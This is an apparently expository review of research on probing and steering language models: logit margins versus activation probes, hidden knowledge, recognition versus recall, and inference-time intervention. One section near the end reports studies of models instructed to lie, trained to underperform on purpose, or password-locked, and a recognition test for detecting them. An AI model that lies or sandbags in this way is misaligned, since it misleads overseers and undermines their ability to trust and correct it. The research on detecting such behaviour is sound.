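*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) used the logit margin to find where a correct verdict gets lost, mainly in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model. Each prompt listed an argument's premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked for a YES or NO on whether the conclusion follows. The 600 arguments came from 30 logical structures, each written out on 20 topics. Every argument appeared once with its real conclusion and once with a version containing one change. Most changes turned an affirmative into a negative or the reverse. Others swapped two names, so that the false conclusion contained the same words as the true one.

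The model answered YES on all 1,200 trials, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to 503 more false conclusions generated by fixed rules, and reversing the order of the options did not change its answers.

A probe on the activations at layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 structures, tested it on the thirtieth and repeated this for all 30, so it could not have succeeded by memorising a structure. The logit margin between YES and NO, which needs no training, reached 0.887, so most of the information was also present in the model's output scores. The margin tended to be smaller for false conclusions, but all 1,200 margins were above zero, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above it, so the model always answered YES.

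Villuri and colleagues corrected the margins by subtracting one number, about 2.93, from each. They again chose the number using 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%.

Signal detection theory explains why it rose that far and no further. With equal numbers of true and false items and the criterion at the midpoint, accuracy should be $\Phi(d'/2)$:

| Signal | AUROC | $d'$ from AUROC | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
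|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin, after the correction | 0.887 | 1.71 | 80% | 81.0% |
| Probe | 0.964 | 2.54 | 90% | 89.8% |

A misplaced criterion accounts for 31 points of the 40-percentage-point gap between the model's answers and the probe, and the poorer ranking in the margin accounts for the other 9. Someone who only subtracted one score from the other would have attributed all 40 points to hidden knowledge.

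The correction requires either labelled examples or the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid, in which case setting the cut-off at the median margin works equally well. An existing method that estimates the model's lean from prompts with placeholder text reached only 55.9% accuracy. The cut-off also depends on the wording of the question. A cut-off set for one wording gave 77–83% accuracy on another with a similar lean, and 63–75% where the leans differed by two standard deviations.

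It is less certain that the probe detected logical validity. The signal was weak up to layer 4 and near its maximum by layer 16, which suggests that the model computes it, and a measure of word overlap with the premises reached only 0.759. But a probe on activations from prompts without any premises still reached 0.817. It reached 0.933 on negated conclusions, which often sound odd on their own because of the inserted "not". Conclusions in which two names swap roles are a cleaner test, because the sentence sounds equally natural either way. On these, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the probe with premises reached 0.915. These figures, which Villuri and colleagues report, mean that the headline score of 0.964 mixes logic with plausibility.

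### Three ways to fail

When a model's answers contain no information, the probe and the margin together can narrow down the reason. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes, with a different prediction for each:

| Regime | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated threshold | high | high | Shifting the cut-off, or a prompt that shifts it |
| Misaligned readout | near 0.5 | high | Only a method with access to the activations |
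| Absent knowledge | low | low | Neither of these |

The 0.6B model's problem is mostly a miscalibrated threshold, with a little misalignment. Laubrock's two failing base models are more misaligned. OLMo 2 has a $d'$ of 0.80, so even the best cut-off would yield an accuracy of about 66% on statements that a probe classifies perfectly, which means most of its problem is misalignment.

Apertus doesn't fit the table because its margin ranks the statements backwards. Villuri and colleagues found the same problem when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it contained almost the whole verdict with the sign reversed, and no cut-off can correct that. They describe this as a failure to connect the verdict to the symbols. Laubrock correctly objects that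 their threshold account cannot explain sensitivity below chance, but Villuri and colleagues' own results with letters already show that limit. A reversed margin is best treated as a fourth case, in which swapping the two answers would help.

"Absent" is also too strong a word for what the test shows. It means only that linear probes on single positions found no information beyond what the margin gives, and such probes can miss information that is there, as they did in Reasoning Theater.

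### What changes the threshold

If the criterion is the main problem, rewording the question should change accuracy a lot but barely change the ranking. Villuri and colleagues tried three phrasings, four pairs of answer words and two orders of the options on five models from three families. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had a meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). When the margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance, however good the model was.

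Part of this is arithmetic, because a good ranking with a bad cut-off must produce bad answers. But the ranking's stability is informative. Within each model, the AUROC of the margin varied two to eight times less than accuracy. For Phi-3.5-mini, it stayed between 0.954 and 0.968 across 18 combinations. A low score on a yes-or-no test may therefore reflect the question's wording as much as the model.

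Worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the one-number correction. Four examples raised the 0.6B model's accuracy to 81.9% and lowered the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the margin's AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples also reordered some of the margins, since the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.79 and a uniform shift would have given 1. Letting the model write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. No cut-off on the original margins comes close to that accuracy, so the reasoning must have improved the ranking.

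Larger versions of the model had less to repair:

| Qwen3 chat models | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, only YES or NO allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy after correcting the cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Villuri and colleagues counted 113 of the 8B model's 1,200 free answers as wrong because they contained neither YES nor NO. This makes the 8B model seem to reason worse than the 4B model. Failing to answer YES or NO is a different fault from a shifted criterion, and only the restricted choice between YES and NO reveals it.

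In the 4B model, the probe's advantage over the margin had shrunk to 0.010, but the probe was still useful on hard cases. A probe trained on other structures gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 trials that the model got wrong.

### Two controls

Villuri and colleagues wanted a task in which false conclusions could not be identified from the conclusions alone. They described an ant that starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, then stated a final position and asked whether it was right. Every false position was the true end point of another ant's path. A probe given only the stated position scored exactly 0.500, the expected chance level.

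The 0.6B model again answered YES to every question. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so the model had apparently not computed the answer, and the probe did not produce one on its own. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

The results for short paths qualify the study's main conclusion, that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. A margin AUROC of 0.587 would give about 56% accuracy with the best cut-off, against about 65% for the probe. More than half of what the probe could detect was missing from the margin. The threshold explained most of the gap where the model's internal signal was strong, but much less where it was weak. It may also explain less when a model has to recall a fact, since Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found a 40% relative gap between scores from hidden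 states and output probabilities on factual questions.

The other control concerns models that write their answers freely, as in most work on correctness probes. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusion themselves and used two much stronger models to grade the results. They compared probes with a classifier that used only ten features of the written answer, such as its length, its format and whether it was complete. For the 4B model under strict grading, this answer-surface baseline reached 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models tended to fail by writing fragments and half-conclusions, so the text alone showed that many of the answers were wrong.

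Keyword matching marked 15.7% of answers correct, while strict grading by the stronger models marked 5.5% correct. Keyword matching partly measures what an answer looks like, so a probe that detects an answer's appearance will seem to detect correctness. With keyword labels, the baseline scored 0.870 and the probe 0.856, and the probe's apparent success carried over to new structures. Before the model wrote anything, four measures of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises, predicted success on new structures better than any probe.

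None of this refutes Orgad and colleagues, who probed short trivia answers in larger models. It is harder to tell that an answer is wrong from a name than from half a sentence. But the baseline takes almost no effort to run, and a correctness probe that does not beat it provides no evidence about the model's internals.

### Base models and their chat versions

Villuri and colleagues initially suspected that training on human preferences might separate what a model says from what it computes. A brief check of base models in their discussion suggests that this training is not the source of the YES habit. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already answered YES nearly every time. Its margin had an AUROC of 0.91 and averaged 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The 4B base model's margin averaged close to zero, at −0.2 standard deviations, and the model got 91.4% right. They conclude that the habit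 arises during pretraining in small models, and that post-training neither creates nor removes it.

The evidence shows that the lean can exist before any post-training, but whether post-training makes it worse is open. The figure rose from 2.6 in the 0.6B base model to 4.6 in its chat version, but the base model completed plain text while the chat model saw its usual chat format. With the base model's prompt, the 0.6B chat model's margin AUROC dropped to 0.60, while the 4B chat model's stayed at 0.981. The passage also gives no probe scores for the base models, so we can't tell whether post-training changed the internal signal.

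### Rules for comparing checkpoints

That comparison shows how easily a change of prompt can be mistaken for an effect of training. Laubrock therefore bases his conclusions on comparisons in which the base model and its later versions receive the same plain prompt, and marks all others as confounded. In an early test, he shifted the activations of a fine-tuned model in its chat format, and the answers seemed to use the information in reverse. The reversal disappeared when he gave the model the base model's prompt. Using the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, as the 0.6B chat model shows, so it makes sense to also report results in the chat format separately.

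The order of the options also needs to vary. OLMo 2's base model labeled 89% of the short chat messages AI-written when the options were in one order and none of them when the order was reversed. Laubrock averages the margin over both orders.

The margin between two answer words means little if the model was about to write something else. Laubrock excludes a model from his statistical comparisons when the two words, such as "True" and "False", together receive less than 30% of its probability. The exact threshold is a matter of judgment, but some minimum is necessary, especially for base models.

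Raw margins are not comparable across checkpoints either. Laubrock found that margins for texts of the same class had a standard deviation of 0.2–0.5 in base models and 0.6–2.9 in post-trained ones. A one-unit shift is therefore two to five standard deviations in a base model but can be about a third of one in a post-trained model. Dividing by the standard deviation, as $d'$ does, removes the problem.

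Comparing the internal signal across checkpoints requires two probes. A refit probe, retrained on the later checkpoint, tests whether the information is still present. A frozen probe, trained on the earlier checkpoint and applied unchanged, tests whether the information still lies along the same direction. If only the frozen probe fails, training has rearranged the information without destroying it. If both succeed and the answers have changed, the change is probably in the readout. A study with only frozen probes can mistake rearrangement for loss, and one with only refit probes will miss the rearrangement. Before testing a probe on another checkpoint, Laubrock rescales each checkpoint's activations by their own average and spread, so that the result depends on the direction and not on the size of the activations.

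The test items must keep the two checkpoints from both reaching the highest measurable $d'$, because a real change between them can then go undetected. This maximum rises with the number of statements, from 3.64 for 100 pairs to 4.54 for 748.

Finally, related items have to stay together when the data is split into training and test sets. Otherwise a probe can score well by recognising a topic from its training data. Villuri and colleagues held out whole logical structures, and Laubrock held out whole pairs of statements, or all the texts derived from one original. The margin of error also has to account for this grouping. Laubrock's 103 newspaper segments come from only 14 articles, and he warns that his confidence intervals for them are probably too narrow, even though he calculated them by resampling whole articles.

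## Right answers encoded behind wrong ones

A yes-or-no question supplies both possible answers, but a model asked to name a town or an author has to produce the answer itself. Researchers asked the chat model Mistral-7b-instruct 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. A correctness probe nevertheless chose "Blaenavon" as the best answer.

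### Choosing among thirty answers

The example comes from Orgad and colleagues, who tested the base and chat versions of two small models. They sampled thirty answers to each question, scored every answer with a probe at the tokens that spell it out, and kept the one with the highest score. They compared this choice with the model's default answer, which always takes the most probable next token, and with a majority vote among the thirty. The table gives the percentage of questions each method got right:

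| Model | Trivia: default | Trivia: majority | Trivia: probe | Maths: default | Maths: majority | Maths: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b, base | 63 | 65 | 62 | 25 | 49 | 60 |
| Mistral-7b, chat | 63 | 67 | 71 | 55 | 57 | 70 |
| Llama-3-8b, base | 66 | 68 | 68 | 30 | 62 | 70 |
| Llama-3-8b, chat | 69 | 71 | 73 | 89 | 91 | 91 |

On trivia, the probe beat the majority vote only in the chat models, and only by 2 to 4 points. On maths problems, the probe improved on the base models' default answers by 35 and 40 points, but the majority vote alone improved on them by 24 and 32. So most of the ability missing from the default answers was visible in the models' other answers.

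The probe helped most on trivia questions like the Welsh one, where a model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but also gave the right one at least once. It picked the right answer for 53% of these questions in the Mistral chat model, compared with 27% in the base version, and for 43% in the Llama chat model, compared with 35% in the base version. Drawing one of the thirty answers at random succeeded 15–22% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because a random draw usually returns the common wrong answer. For the Welsh question, choosing at random between the two towns would be right half the time. Orgad and colleagues did not compare the probe with a random choice among the distinct answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the 53% reflects knowledge.

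They also trained probes to predict what kind of error a model would make on trivia. The probes were much better at recognising questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84–0.90) than questions on which it kept repeating one wrong answer (0.59–0.67). *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely explanation. When an error comes from a strong association learned in training, the model is recalling something, as it does with a correct fact, so its activations are largely similar. Correctness probes may therefore be least reliable on a model's most persistent errors.

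The probes also don't detect correctness in general. Orgad and colleagues trained them on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scores were above 0.5, but the researchers counted a reversed ranking as a success, so no score could fall below 0.5. The probes did little better than the output logits alone, except when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, as two sets of factual questions do.

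A correctness probe might not need the activations of the model that answered. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared classifiers trained on a model's own activations with classifiers trained on another model's. The model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where the models disagreed, but none in mathematical reasoning. Much of what a correctness probe detects may therefore be question difficulty, which another model's activations encode just as well.

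### Ranking the right answer first

A more careful test compares the answers to one question with each other, so that the question's difficulty cannot help. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built their definition of knowledge on this idea. For a question $q$, they form every pair of one correct answer $a$ and one plausible incorrect answer $\tilde a$, and count how often a scoring method $S$ ranks the correct one higher:

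$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

This is essentially an AUROC for a single question, so a misplaced cut-off cannot lower it.

The scoring method can be external or internal. External methods use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability of generating the whole answer, with or without a correction for its length. Another, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to "correct" when it is shown the question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method is a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

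Their example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. For Gemma-2-9B, the scores were:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
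| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. By probability of generation, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so $K_q$ is 3/8, or 0.375. P(True) gives 0.625, because the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" doesn't count as a win. The probe gives 1, although it scores all six candidates below 0.5 and would have rejected them all with an ordinary cut-off.

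The full study tested three chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues did not test base versions, reasoning that people mostly use chat models. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another model mark them. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so they added it by hand.

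The probe beat every external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average relative advantage over the best external method was 40%, equivalent to raising $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70. The advantage ranged from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma.

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe could still use the model's activations to rank the correct answer above every wrong one once the correct answer was supplied. Counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01 lowers the share to 7.2% of all questions.

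Gekhman and colleagues anticipated the objection that a probe might detect uncertainty rather than knowledge, since a model can represent an answer as doubtful without encoding the right one. They reply that ranking all the candidate answers to one question is a much stricter test than sorting answers to many different questions. They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing its correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. This should teach the probe to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, not just to recognise questions that are easy for the model.

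Their reply is convincing on uncertainty, but the comparison still gives the probe an unfair advantage. It was trained on 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, while the external methods had no training. Few-shot examples might have improved P(True), as they improved the answers in Villuri and colleagues' study of logical arguments. Wording in the training data may also have helped the probe tell right answers from wrong ones. All its correct examples matched the dataset's reference answer exactly, while its wrong examples came from sampling at a high temperature, which produces more erratic text. The answers the researchers added by hand also used the reference wording. A classifier given only the answer's text, like the answer-surface baseline, would show how much this mattered.

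### Recognising an answer and producing one

If a probe works only after somebody has supplied the right answer, it may show only that recognition is easier than recall. People often recognise a name they could not have recalled, and students find multiple-choice questions easier than open ones.

This objection does not explain the 40% gap. The best external method was P(True) in every case, and it is given the proposed answer just as the probe is, so both measure recognition. The difference between recognition and recall appears when P(True) is compared with the probability of generating an answer. That difference was especially large in Llama, which could confirm, when asked, much of what it failed to produce.

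The objection is stronger against the result on answers the models never produced. Gekhman and colleagues accept that the models fail to recall these answers, and regard that failure as the phenomenon they set out to show. They compare it to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, and cite the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (what speakers know of their language) and performance (how they use it). By their definition, a model that ranks every answer correctly knows the fact, even if it can't state it.

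That is a reasonable use of the word "know", but such knowledge has limited practical use. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, the figure rose to 32.0%, but outside an experiment someone would already have to know the answer to add it.

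The supplied answer may also help the model recall the fact. Language models often learn a fact in one direction only. A model that has read that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may name the club when asked about the band, but not the band when asked about the club. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 post-trained models. GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions about facts it had stored when they were asked in the original direction, but only 74% when they were reversed. With multiple-choice options, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Seeing "Oasis" among the options may let the model retrieve the fact in the direction it learned. Similarly, seeing "Volvo Buses" might help a model recall the B58, even if it can't name the manufacturer when given only "B58".

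Calderon and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Inside-Out, suggest that models can recall some apparently hidden knowledge, but only in the right context. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the Wikipedia passage it came from, or answer a question placed after that passage. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. When such models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed.

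But their definitions exaggerate the gap. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if the model passed all four of the other tests. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would appear to have stored 99% of the facts but to know only 66%. Random failures cannot explain why reversed questions and obscure facts were harder, so the recall problem is real, but its size is uncertain.

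In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 chat models a much smaller hint, only the first token of the correct answer, and let them continue. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random token in the same place lowered accuracy.

The first token of an answer can be a hint, since anyone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities, and gave each question both first tokens. The right token for one question was the wrong one for the other, and the model had assigned the two tokens about equal probability. They used only questions where the right first token was not among the model's leading candidates. In four models, the right token led to a more confident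 continuation 60–67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore contained some information, though not a lot, about right answers that were not among their leading candidates.

This information was hard to use without the answer key. Sok and colleagues tried 36 possible first characters with Llama-3.1-8B and used the model's confidence to choose among the results, but this improved accuracy very little. The correct first character usually scored higher than most alternatives but lower than the wrong one the model already preferred.

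### Correct words that were not chosen

Output scores avoid the recognition problem because the model produces them before anyone shows it an answer. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure called Hits@k, the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the $k$ most probable tokens. On questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, LLaMA3-8B scored 17.2% for $k = 1$ and 57.9% for $k = 5$. With $k = 100$, it reached 90.5% on the best-known subjects. The paper concludes that models store much more knowledge than they express.

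The figures are much too high. Tao and colleagues counted a token as a match if it shared three consecutive letters with the correct answer, so "King" would count for "Washington". Among a hundred tokens, at least one is likely to match by chance. Another of their experiments gives a better idea of how much knowledge can be recovered. Their prompt allowed the model to answer "unsure", and when they blocked that response, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on the best-known subjects rose only from 9.8% to 13.6%. The largest gain, in LLaMA3-70B, was from 11.2% to 23.0%. They did not test any model in both a base and a chat version.

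Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, did make that comparison, using a stricter measure on nine base and nine chat models from the Qwen and Llama families. They added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all accepted names for the correct answer. In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint" had a probability of 0.244, "St" 0.115 and "C" 0.131, but the model produced "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because it had the highest probability of any single token, 0.312. The correct answer had a higher total probability, but that probability was split among several names.

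For 16–47% of their wrong answers, the chat models gave the correct answer's possible first tokens a combined probability of at least 0.2, and this share rose with model size. But in about four fifths of these cases, the model chose one of those tokens and then continued to a different answer. If the correct answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Lambert", the high probability of "Adam" may have had nothing to do with Smith. Only the remaining cases, 3–10% of all errors, are good evidence that the correct answer was available but the model gave another.

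In these remaining cases, the average probability of the wrong token that ranked first rose with model size in chat models, from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama and from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen. In the Llama base models it stayed between 0.26 and 0.33, and it was similar in the smallest and largest Qwen base models. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, and not size alone, makes models commit more firmly to an answer, right or wrong.

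Yeom and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the models, using multiple-choice questions. Probes on the last layer were better at predicting whether an answer would be right in chat models than in base models, by 0.08 in AUROC on average. The probability of the correct option was also a better predictor in chat models, by 0.29. They infer that tuning changes the activations somewhat, but changes how the model turns them into output much more. The results fit this explanation, but the base models often began with filler words instead of an answer, so part of the 0.29 may come from when the model answers rather than how it uses what it represents.

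### False statements and instructed lies

A model can also encode that a statement is false without being able to produce the true answer. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell made an early attempt to detect this with a classifier. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they ran true and false statements through two base models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2-7B, and recorded activations at five layers between the 16th and the 32nd. For each layer, they trained a small neural network with three hidden layers on five topics and tested it on a sixth.

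Their 2023 paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, ran this test on statements from a prepared dataset, so the classifier measured whether the models recognized falsehoods, not whether they were lying. The classifier was also fragile, as shown by the failures on negated sentences that Levinstein and Herrmann reported. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested the same kind of classifier on altered versions of the statements and concluded that it depends on their superficial resemblance to familiar text.

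Instructed lying is a clearer case of a model having the right answer but giving the wrong one. In *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), James Campbell, Richard Ren and Phillip Guo prompted the chat model LLaMA-2-70b-chat to answer true-or-false questions dishonestly. Using probes and activation patching, they found five layers that seemed especially important for the lying. Intervening on 46 attention heads (parallel units within a layer's attention component) in these layers was enough to make the model answer honestly despite the instruction. The model must therefore have retained the information needed for the honest answer while it lied. Because the model was instructed to lie, the experiment does not show that ordinary errors arise in the same way.

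Later work has tried to distinguish answers that a model encodes but does not give from answers it lacks. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a method from criminal investigation, in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger response to the true one. The test gives a model a question with several candidate answers and uses the model's activations to determine which candidate it represents as correct. The test needs neither labelled true statements nor an honest copy of the model for comparison.

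Dingeto tested models instructed to deceive, models trained to underperform on purpose, and models that answer properly only after a password. Recognition scores stayed between 0.85 and 0.93. He also tested models after "unlearning", a form of training meant to remove knowledge, had erased the relevant facts. Recognition then fell to the level of questions the model had never been able to answer. If the probe had only learned what correct answers look like, it should have kept working after the facts were gone.

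## Changing answers by shifting activations

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Unlike probing, which leaves the model's answers unchanged, it can show whether a truth direction affects the output. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried this on three first-generation LLaMA models in *Inference-Time Intervention*. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still compare new methods with theirs.

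### Inference-Time Intervention, step by step

The method works on attention heads, of which LLaMA-7B has 32 in each of its 32 layers. Each head produces a short vector of 128 numbers, and a matrix maps these vectors back to full size before the layer adds them to the main activation. Li and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. **Probe every head.** They paired the 817 questions of TruthfulQA with their listed true and false answers, which gave 5,918 pairs. They ran each pair through the model, recorded every head's output at the last token, and trained one logistic regression per head to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than guessing. The best, head 18 in layer 14, classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly.
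2. **Select heads.** They ranked the heads by this accuracy and kept the top 48.
3. **Compute a direction.** For each selected head, they took the direction from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones.
4. **Scale it.** They measured how much the head's output normally varies along that direction and multiplied this standard deviation by a strength, usually 15 or 20.
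5. **Add it at every token.** The model writes its answer with the shift in place from the first word to the last.

As a formula, the attention part of a layer becomes

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \sum_{h} Q_h^l\left(a_h^l + \alpha\,\sigma_h^l\,\theta_h^l\right)$$

where $a_h^l$ is the normal output of head $h$ in layer $l$, $Q_h^l$ is the matrix that maps it back to full size, $\theta_h^l$ is the direction, $\sigma_h^l$ is the standard deviation along it and $\alpha$ is the strength. For heads outside the top 48, $\theta_h^l$ is zero.

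A strength of 15 shifts a head's output by 15 standard deviations along its direction, much further than the output would normally move. But the size of the shift alone doesn't explain the effect, because random directions at a strength of 20 left LLaMA's score almost unchanged.

The added vector is also the same for every question, so Li and colleagues point out that it can be built permanently into the model's bias terms, the constants that each layer already adds. A constant contains no information about mirrors, Macbeth or the weather in Paris, so any specific fact in a corrected answer must come from the model.

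### LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

LLaMA-7B is a base model. Alpaca and Vicuna are chat models that other groups made from it by supervised fine-tuning, without preference training. A judge model marked each answer as true or not, and as informative or not. The models were prompted to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, and that reply counts as true but uninformative. The main score is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, so a model can't score well by declining every question.

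| Percentages, before → after the shift | LLaMA-7B (base) | Alpaca (fine-tuned) | Vicuna (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True × informative | 30.5 → 42.3 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 51.5 → 74.0 |
| True | 31.6 → 45.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 55.6 → 88.6 |
| Informative (the first row divided by the second) | 97 → 94 | 99 → 98 | 93 → 84 |
| Multiple choice | 25.7 → 28.8 | 27.8 → 31.9 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

The fine-tuned models gained much more than the base model, but the multiple-choice scores don't support the conclusion that fine-tuned models leave more of what they represent as true out of their answers. These scores measure whether a model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones, and they rose by only 3 to 6 points in all three models. The shift changed what the models wrote far more than how they ranked answers they were given.

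The printed examples suggest that one reason may be that the shift helps more with rejecting a myth than with recalling a fact, although Li and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which categories gained most. On superstitions, the shift turned 8 of 22 answers from false to true and none from true to false. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the model predicted seven years of bad luck without the shift and said that the pieces will break with it. On weather, 10 of 17 answers were false both with and without the shift. For example, when asked where it rains literally all the time, the model changed its answer from the Pacific Northwest to the tropical rainforest.

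Shifting activations must do more than make the model reject myths, because with the same directions and settings, LLaMA-7B also did better on three question sets that are not about misconceptions. The share of questions on which it chose the true answer over false ones rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects.

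The shift that produced these gains also made the models less helpful. As its strength increased, the models replied "I have no comment" more often, so the combined score rose at first and then fell. The shift also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Vicuna's loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which means the typical probability it gave to the actual next word fell by about half.

Prompting also did better than shifting activations when both methods could use only 5% of the questions. Putting worked examples in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B to 49.5%, while the shift raised it to 43.5%. Using both raised it to 51.4%.

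Li and colleagues presented the method as a way to close the gap between "knowing" and "telling". The usual evidence for that gap is that the probe was 83% accurate while the model's own answers were roughly 30% accurate, but these figures measure different tasks. The probe, trained on thousands of labelled examples, classified supplied answers one at a time as true or false, and guessing would have got about half of them right. The model had to compose an answer that was both true and informative. The roughly 50-point difference therefore partly reflects the difference between recognising an answer and producing one, so it can't be used to measure unused knowledge.

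One comparison in the study has held up better. Shifting activations along the difference of means raised LLaMA-7B's score to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probes' own weights, 33.4% for directions from contrast-consistent search and 31.2% for random directions. Li and colleagues infer that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text, which agrees with what Marks and Tegmark found for true-or-false verdicts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the earliest case of a "read/write dissociation", where the best direction for classifying activations is not the best one for changing them.

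### Later versions

The original method uses the same strength for every question, which is one of its weaknesses. *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested five strengths and found that different questions needed different ones. For some questions, such as which flag is red with a gold star, no strength produced the right answer. Models were scored by the geometric mean of truthfulness and accuracy, where "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not accurate. Even at the best of the five strengths, chosen after seeing the results, the shift raised Llama-2-Chat-7B only from 45.1 to 49.9 on TruthfulQA and lowered Vicuna-7B from 43.1 to 41.5.

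This result is disappointing, since the model gained more than 20 points in the original study. But Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe using the probe weights as directions, which worked much less well than the difference of means in the original comparison. Their own system runs the model at all five strengths and trains a small classifier to pick an answer or decline. It scored 49.6 on Llama-2-Chat-7B and 45.0 on Vicuna.

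More recent methods lose less information. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) treats the model's layers as approximately linear and computes the shifts with a technique from control engineering. It improved Llama-3-8B's combined score on TruthfulQA by about 17%, while more than 96% of the answers remained informative. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) steers towards correct answers and still uses Inference-Time Intervention as a baseline.

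Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, also scored each head, but instead of adding a vector they multiplied the head's output by a factor that grows with its probe accuracy. Their probes test whether an answer agrees with a text or image in the prompt, which is narrower than whether it is true. They found that a model and its fine-tuned descendants mostly share the same high-scoring heads. Head scores in language models correlated at about 0.77–0.98 with those in the image-reading models built on them, so scores from the parent model also worked in its descendants.

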